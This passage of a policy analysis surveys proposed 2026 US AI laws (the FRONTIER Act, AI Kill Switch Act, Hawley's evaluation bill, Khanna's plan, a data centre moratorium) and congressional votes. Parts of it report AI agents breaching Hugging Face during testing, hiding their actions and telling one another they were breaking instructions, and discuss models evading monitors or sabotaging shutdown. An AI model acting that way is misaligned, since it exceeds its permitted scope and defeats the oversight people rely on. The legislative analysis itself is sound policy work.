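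As with the department in the Sanders bill, much would depend on the official in charge. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Trump wrote in September 2026 that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax. An energy secretary who shared that view could certify every model within a week. But MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration also forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in law. An order that Trump signed in June only invites companies to submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the same officials had the power to certify models, they could refuse some companies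 for long periods and quickly approve others.

Delay can have the same effect as a refusal, and the bill, read literally, could cause such a delay without any amendment. The restriction on release would apply from the day the bill became law, but the programme that companies must join might not exist for another 90 days, so no company could comply in the meantime. The same problem would return after seven years, because the bill ends the programme without expressly ending the restriction. A court would probably refuse to fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, and Congress could fix the gap by adding a sentence.

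Slow testing is the more realistic worry. The bill sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. If courts decided that taking part meant completing one, an underfunded programme with a long queue could hold models back for months, though a queue would hardly matter if taking part only meant joining and answering requests. Industry lobbyists would presumably ask for a time limit after which a company could release its model, which would remove most of the risk that delays would amount to a ban.

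The Chemical Facility Security News review predicts a different route to regulation. It accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory power, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into a real one. The annual plans would keep licensing in front of Congress, but they wouldn't make a licensing law certain. Such a law would face the same committees, 60-vote threshold and possible veto as any other bill, and Congress could let the programme expire.

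### Earlier proposals

In the last Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation that was tougher than S. 2938. It included independent licensing of sophisticated AI and safety brakes for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's committee guide. S. 2938 only requires the department to cover licensing in its recommendations.

The bill's nearest precursor was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with the Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King (U.S. Congress, *S. 5616*, 2024). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, it dealt only with extreme chemical,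 biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats to national security. Hawley's bill assigned the work to the Department of Energy instead and added loss of control, jobs and civil liberties to the concerns it covered.

Romney's bill had no real chance of passing, because that Congress ended 15 days after he introduced it, and he retired at the same time. In ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress.

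Sources disagree on whether the bill moved past introduction. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists it among the bills that the Senate Homeland Security Committee "advanced", but AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page in a science policy tracker, lists introduction as the only action. The tracker is more likely to be right, because the guide also lists the Judiciary Committee as having "advanced" the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which was an outline and not a bill that a committee could report.

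### Two cosponsors and no markup

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. By June 2026 nothing more had happened, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill then had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee who was almost certainly Marsha Blackburn.

The low number probably has several causes. For a Republican, signing on meant supporting a regulation while the White House was warning that regulation would hold back American companies. It also meant backing a bill that forced companies to hand over secrets and included the word "nationalization". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was promoting a different idea, the SANDBOX Act, in the committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster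 U.S. leadership*. Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out products under relaxed rules. Senators gain little by signing on to a bill that the chair is unlikely to bring up.

Other senators had bills of their own. Marsha Blackburn wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would place a duty of care on AI developers, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced an AI risk management bill in 2026, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports. The count of two also predates the Hugging Face breach, so it is a poor guide to how many senators would back such a bill now.

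The breach gave the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, a new argument. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. By then, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader draft that would let the government block unsafe models, which S. 2938 would not (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

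Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day, but it did not move his bill forward. The Homeland Security subcommittee that held the hearing could not mark up the bill, which was in the Commerce Committee. Hawley used the hearing to argue for liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him dismissing "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". In October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or should have known, were capable of it. The threat of liability might make companies more careful, but the act would not require them to test agents before release.

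The main House proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act, are not companions to S. 2938. Other senators also support evaluating AI models. Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing and verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants robust evaluation by third parties. Cruz has not endorsed either plan, but he said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports.

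## Bills that would license, suspend or shut down advanced AI

Hawley's bill would make companies take part in testing, but it would not let officials stop a model that did badly. On 23 July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give officials the power to stop models. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary shut one down after an incident. Other proposals would license models before training, ban AI that improves itself, or stop the construction of data centres.

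### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Hawley's bill, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

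A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count as damage. The incident must involve weapons help that the public could not get elsewhere, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control.

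The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based only on a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, which leaves five days to issue a final one. A final order issued on 12 April would run until 11 July. Until the final order was issued, the company could go to court only on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people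 who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders could reach further than anything in Hawley's bill. They could halt training and in-house use as well as sales, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But each order applies to particular models from one developer. To stop everyone from building superintelligence, the secretary would need a separate finding against every company that came close, and would have to renew each one every 90 days.

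The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the secretary suspend a model that already poses a real risk of causing a disaster years from now. A court might well reject that reading, because it makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

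The same section would also take power away from the government, because any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under that section. A company could ask a court to block any other order of that kind. Had the section been law when officials forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Anthropic could have challenged them if they had used that ground. Other laws could authorise such action only if they expressly referred to this section. A ban would therefore need to include that reference, which would take only one line.

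Except in emergencies, the act relies on disclosure and independent checks. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations, not the models. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

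Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would ordinarily test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A system that promised to cure enough diseases could therefore pass despite a real chance of causing mass deaths. A ban on superintelligence starts from a very different premise.

### State law and Trahan's rewrite

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. A state law that required a licence before training would probably fall under the auditing clause, which covers certification and approval by outsiders. A flat state ban on superintelligence involves no certificate, so it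 might survive.

Trahan's reported rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. California could then keep tougher rules or write new ones. The rewrite would expand safety incident reporting, in addition to the audits of recursive self-improvement.

Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the start of December, and the change to pre-emption is probably the hardest for him to accept. Much of the bill's appeal to companies is that they could follow one national rule instead of several state laws. The original bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Some of the Republicans might not join Trahan in backing a new version.

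### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing the system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. These companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down altogether. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

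The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but the action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred.

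The threshold for an incident is fairly low. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage counts, but so does concealing an action from a monitoring system, even if nobody is hurt. Pursuing a goal the developer did not intend also counts. AI agents do this in small ways quite often, so a secretary who wanted to act would usually have an incident to cite.

The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

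If a company found that a model still in training could design a dangerous virus, the commerce secretary could halt the training under the FRONTIER Act. The homeland security secretary could not act under the Kill Switch Act, because no incident would have occurred and the company would not yet be selling the model. If a model already on sale hid some of its actions from its monitors, with no sign of a wider danger, the Kill Switch Act would apply, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably would not.

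Much of the bill's publicity came from the Hugging Face breach, but the text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and may not cover it. The bill excludes conduct during structured testing, and according to METR's investigation, the agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when the breach happened. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment.

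A kill switch is also least reliable against superintelligence. The bill's strongest remedy is an order to shut a system down, but the first incident on its list is sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a system capable of that might not be stopped by another one. The act could still be useful against the less capable systems that companies sell now. Every order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records so investigators could find out what went wrong.

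Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026, and in September he asked Speaker Johnson to call members back to Washington to legislate on AI. Johnson refused, telling CNN that lawmakers should be careful to "not smother American innovation", as the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

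### Khanna's licensing plan

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley and cosponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, wants to go further than either July bill. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The prohibition would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report of a summary Khanna shared. Khanna had not introduced the bill by mid-November.

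The agency would license both the training and the release of models, so it could stop a project before a dangerous system existed. It would also set standards for kill switches and air gaps, which keep a computer off outside networks, and regulate the advanced chips that the companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every leading company and report directly to the agency. Developers would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, so insurers could also block a release by refusing coverage.

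Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Unauthorised deployment would be harder to prosecute than under the Sanders bill, which also punishes recklessness.

The plan's immediate effect depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. Khanna describes it as AI that people no longer train because it "can train itself", and he says that companies cannot do this yet (IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* (2026)). Under that definition, the ban would stop nothing that companies now sell. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that AI was already rapidly improving itself. If the law covered the kind of research Amodei has in mind, it would disrupt the leading companies immediately.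 A company might also have a human researcher approve each training run and argue that its AI was not improving itself, so the drafters would have to specify how much human control is enough to fall outside the ban.

Khanna's ban would formally be temporary, but how long it lasted would depend on the agency. Trump said in September that the companies are "really going to be policing each other", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, so an agency he staffed would probably lean towards approval. Khanna also wants a treaty with China on self-improving AI, with verification and monitoring of the leading laboratories.

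### Frameworks that are not yet bills

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has built on the Sanders and Casar proposal. His framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent AI safety agency and make companies report breaches. According to Crowell & Moring, it would ban recursive self-improvement separately, unlike the September bill, so that ban would not rely on the disputed list of precursor traits. El-Sayed cannot introduce a bill until he takes his seat in January.

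Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has a milder framework in which developers would promptly report serious safety incidents, including loss of control of autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and "unsafe" recursive self-improvement. The word "unsafe" implies that some self-improvement would be acceptable, which is the main difference between her position and El-Sayed's.

Two other efforts are bipartisan. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for AI legislation, which they have not yet turned into a bill. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from California Democrat George Whitesides and North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track AI's ability to improve itself. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more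 than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. The bill would not prohibit anything, but NIST's measurements could help define the limit in a later ban.

### The data centre moratorium

In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Twenty megawatts would power about 1,000 such racks.

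Companies could still use their existing data centres, including to train a superintelligence. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, so a company might have to choose between training a new model and serving its customers. The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from moving the work abroad.

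The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Local communities would have the power to reject data centres, and building them would have to create union jobs. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress could repeal the act without meeting any of these conditions, since one Congress cannot bind a later one.

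This makes the moratorium much harder to end than the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which a cooperative secretary could end. The president could not lift the moratorium alone, and 41 senators could keep it in place by filibustering the bills that would end it. This also gives companies a strong reason to fight it from the start.

Sanders introduced S. 4214 without cosponsors, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Restricting data centres is nonetheless popular. In a March Gallup poll cited by the Los Angeles Times, seven in ten people opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. People may object to a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills, so these figures are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

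### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Bans superintelligence | Bans recursive self-improvement | Pauses | Licenses models | Can suspend models | Overrides state law | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | No | No | No, only verifiers | Yes, for 90 days at a time after a provisional order | Yes, in three areas | Republican and Democrat |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | No | No | Yes, after an incident, with no end date | Only on disclosure of company information | Democrat and Republican |
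| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No | Yes, until safeguards and approval | Only self-improving AI | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Democrat |
| El-Sayed's framework | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Democrat |
| Cantwell's framework | Not reported | No, requires reports of unsafe cases | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Democrat |
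| Data centre moratorium, S. 4214 | No | No | Data centre construction only | No, but demands a law on approval | No | No | Independent |

Both bills with Republican authors would let an official stop a dangerous model, but neither would ban any type of AI in advance. Every proposal in the table that would ban superintelligence or self-improving AI comes only from Democrats.

### Whether partial measures lead to a ban or replace it

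Some supporters of a ban also want these measures. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, backs the Kill Switch Act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A month before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, called for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Khanna is likewise cosponsoring the ban while preparing a bill of his own.

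The first argument for this approach is that enforcing a ban would require an agency to know which companies are training large models, inspect their work, protect their secrets and take them to court. An agency with two years' experience of audits and incident reports would be much better at this than one that started on the day the ban took effect. The reports would also give Congress evidence about how often companies lose control of their systems. Finally, a Republican who had voted to let an official stop one dangerous model would have accepted that the government may stop models, so later arguments would be about which ones.

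Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals in roughly this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of chlorofluorocarbons, and in 1990 governments strengthened it to require a full phase-out by 2000. The first limit gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes, which made the phase-out easier to accept.

The opposite argument is that Congress will pass a mild bill and consider the problem solved. The best evidence comes from supporters of the Kill Switch Act. Moran said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Mark Beall, another backer, said in Lieu's announcement that the bill would let American AI "accelerate". Both men seem to see a kill switch as a way to make faster development acceptable. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic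 About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects his fears of a runaway superintelligence but agrees that advanced AI deserves a "thoughtful and appropriate regulatory framework". A modest bill would let members of Congress who share that view vote for limits on AI without moving closer to a ban.

Most voters who think AI is developing too fast have no particular bill in mind, so a senator could tell them that Congress had acted, and a company could point to its licensed verifier. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also restrict other federal action against imminent risks and stop some states from going further.

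Nuclear testing is the precedent for this view. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and public protest faded once fallout declined. But testing continued underground for decades. Countries did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

The ozone agreement cut production of the harmful chemicals, while the 1963 treaty mostly moved the tests underground. By that comparison, Khanna's plan is more likely than the Kill Switch Act to lead towards a ban, because it would restrict development itself and give companies a reason to invest in other kinds of AI. The Kill Switch Act would leave development alone until something went wrong. It would not obstruct a ban, but it would do little to prepare for one.

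The worry about lost demand also assumes that Congress would pass a ban if it had nothing milder to vote for. If it wouldn't pass one anyway, campaigners who opposed the milder bills could end up with no law. They could instead support those bills while opposing the clauses that would hinder a later ban. Trahan's narrower version of pre-emption would remove one such clause.

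## Who in each party would vote for limits on AI companies

Even with every Democrat in favour, a ban would need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. The most likely candidates are Republicans who already distrust the big technology companies. They share many of Sanders's and Casar's complaints, but so far they have used those complaints to argue for testing, liability and child protection. None of the leading senators among them has endorsed a ban.

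### What each side fears

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and nearly 300 people filled the ballroom, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Both men have attacked the industry's leaders as oligarchs. Bannon promised that Americans are "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026), and Sanders wrote of "Big Tech oligarchs" when he announced his bill.

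Sanders's main fear is that companies chasing profit will build something nobody can control. Axios reports that he describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that it threatens democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar worries about people misusing AI as well as AI escaping human control, and Common Dreams quotes his warning that superintelligence could kill countless people if "the wrong humans" wielded it.

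Other Democrats share the distrust but have not sponsored a ban. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. In December, after the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, she said his actions showed why "he cannot be trusted" to go without regulation. Chris Murphy wrote on X in November 2025 that AI would destroy us unless regulating it became a national priority. His bill with Hawley is much narrower and deals with liability for hacking by AI agents.

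At his hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk. He argues that an AI agent is a product, and that if it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it recklessly should pay. He also rejected proposals to let AI companies help write the rules and to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety.

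Blackburn has gone further in repeating the warnings. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything". She called his message alarming but hardly surprising. Most of the article is about sexual images of children, chatbots that encouraged children to kill themselves, copies of musicians' voices, and electricity prices near data centres. She asked for a single national rulebook and did not mention a ban. She may not be in the Senate to vote on one, because she announced in 2025 that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

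Bannon has come closer to a ban than either senator. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. That would be a long pause rather than a ban. By September 2026 he was telling the assembly "We're not doomers". According to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he wants regulation but no halt to American AI development. This is compatible with the statement he signed, because a company can develop AI without building superintelligence. But a senator who followed Bannon would probably vote against the pause in the Sanders bill.

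The two sides also draw different conclusions from the industry's warnings. Sanders argues that if company leaders admit they are losing control, society should stop them. Bannon told NPR that new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and shift their financial risks to the public. Hawley is also suspicious of executives who say their products are out of control but don't accept the blame. Republicans who think this way see licensing as a favour to the biggest companies and lawsuits as a way to punish them.

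### The vote of 99 to 1

This distrust produced its largest vote in the summer of 2025, over a moratorium on state AI regulation. Ted Cruz had floated the idea at a hearing that May, and the House put a ten-year version into the budget reconciliation bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. Reconciliation is for budget matters, so the Senate needed to link the moratorium to federal funding. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, published a text under which states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have to observe the moratorium, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

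The moratorium on enforcing state AI laws was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its backers argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American firms in their competition with China, the Daily Herald reports. The opposition was broader and included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

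Blackburn and Cruz then negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including those that protect children online and performers' voices and likenesses. About a day later, on Monday 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored the amendment.

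The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the vote came at about 4:30 the next morning during a "vote-a-rama", a long run of quick votes on amendments to a budget bill. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted against deleting it, so Cruz voted to remove his own proposal.

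The industry and the president's advisers can therefore lose badly in a Republican Senate. All but one of the 53 Republicans voted against a provision of the president's main tax bill that Meta and Microsoft strongly wanted. The vote also showed how much influence state officials have with Republican senators. Any federal ban that overrode stricter state laws would meet some of the same opposition.

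The vote is weak evidence about a ban, though, because it imposed no duty on any company. It protected nearly 100 state AI laws, many of them on matters such as deepfakes, and a senator who wanted no federal regulation could support it as a defence of states' rights. Blackburn argued on the floor that states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Cantwell said the result would let senators work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

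The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was almost certain to fail, and its supporters had nothing to gain from an unpopular vote for it at 4:30 in the morning. A vote two days earlier on the five-year version would have been much better evidence of where Republicans stood.

### Votes and signatures since then

Later measures ask more of AI companies and have attracted fewer Republicans. On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a procedure that moves a bill forward without a vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the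 United States but let companies decide when to use it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

| Measure | What it would do | Support on record | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the state-law moratorium, July 2025 | Leave state AI laws in force | 99 to 1 | 52 of 53 senators |
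| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Make companies take part in federal testing | Two cosponsors by June 2026 | Hawley and almost certainly Blackburn |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and allow emergency suspensions | 11 cosponsors by mid-November 2026 | Obernolte and some cosponsors |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Make companies keep a kill switch | No vote, after one objection | Kennedy, with Paul against |
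| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, November 2026 | Change permitting rules and protect electricity customers from data centre costs | 73 to 25 to advance | At least 26 senators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause the largest models | Sanders, Casar, Ansari, Khanna and others | None among its prominent backers |

Paul's objection doesn't show how the other 98 senators would have voted, and some would surely have supported Kennedy's bill. Cruz has said he hopes to make progress on a bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is writing about AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats. The bill would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also lists Thune with Klobuchar and Cruz on a revived AI safety bill. A united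 Democratic caucus needs four Republicans, and Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune would make four. But they have associated themselves with different measures, all milder than a ban.

The House has more Republicans willing to put their names to limits on AI companies, including Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler of New York. Their votes would help override a veto. None of the three has sponsored legislation that would ban a type of AI in advance.

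### How the break-ins moved members

Members had two sets of break-ins to react to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the open internet during testing and hacked three organisations, as Blackburn recounted. OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that they were breaking their instructions, which made the breach harder to dismiss as an ordinary software fault.

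The rush of proposals came about seven weeks later, after Coxon's resignation. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new plans. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China. Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the hack. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before.

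The break-ins provided evidence and Coxon made the issue more urgent, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. Members credit the hacks. In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, according to Solender. Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it in July and now has more than ten.

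Most of these responses, including Hawley's liability bill, closely fit the incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to track agents and verify who built them. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that also wants to start work on federal rules. A member frightened by agents breaking into computers could support any of these efforts and feel that the problem was being dealt with. Sanders was unusual in citing the attack as a reason to ban a technology that does not yet exist.

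Some Republicans grew more suspicious as the warnings intensified. Cruz called the situation "scary stuff" on television but shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the industry's appeals for regulation "naked political activism".

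Solender points out that the parties still cooperate in crises, and gives the 2022 gun safety law as one example. That law is a useful comparison because it imposed restrictions, unlike the infrastructure and semiconductor spending he also cites. Congress passed it a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and 15 Republican senators voted for it. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 but left out the ban on assault weapons that many Democrats wanted. After a worse AI incident, Congress could easily do something similar, passing narrow limits on AI and leaving out a ban. The bipartisan Senate talks of September 2026 stalled before producing even a narrow law.

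### Where the coalition would split

The disagreement over the new federal department in the Sanders bill is the easiest to settle. Hawley would use the Department of Energy instead. Blackburn's draft would also strengthen testing there, according to a supporter cited in Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Even Bannon has suggested a regulator modeled on the old Atomic Energy Commission. Sponsors of a ban could have the Department of Energy enforce it, rather than a new department, without changing what the ban forbids.

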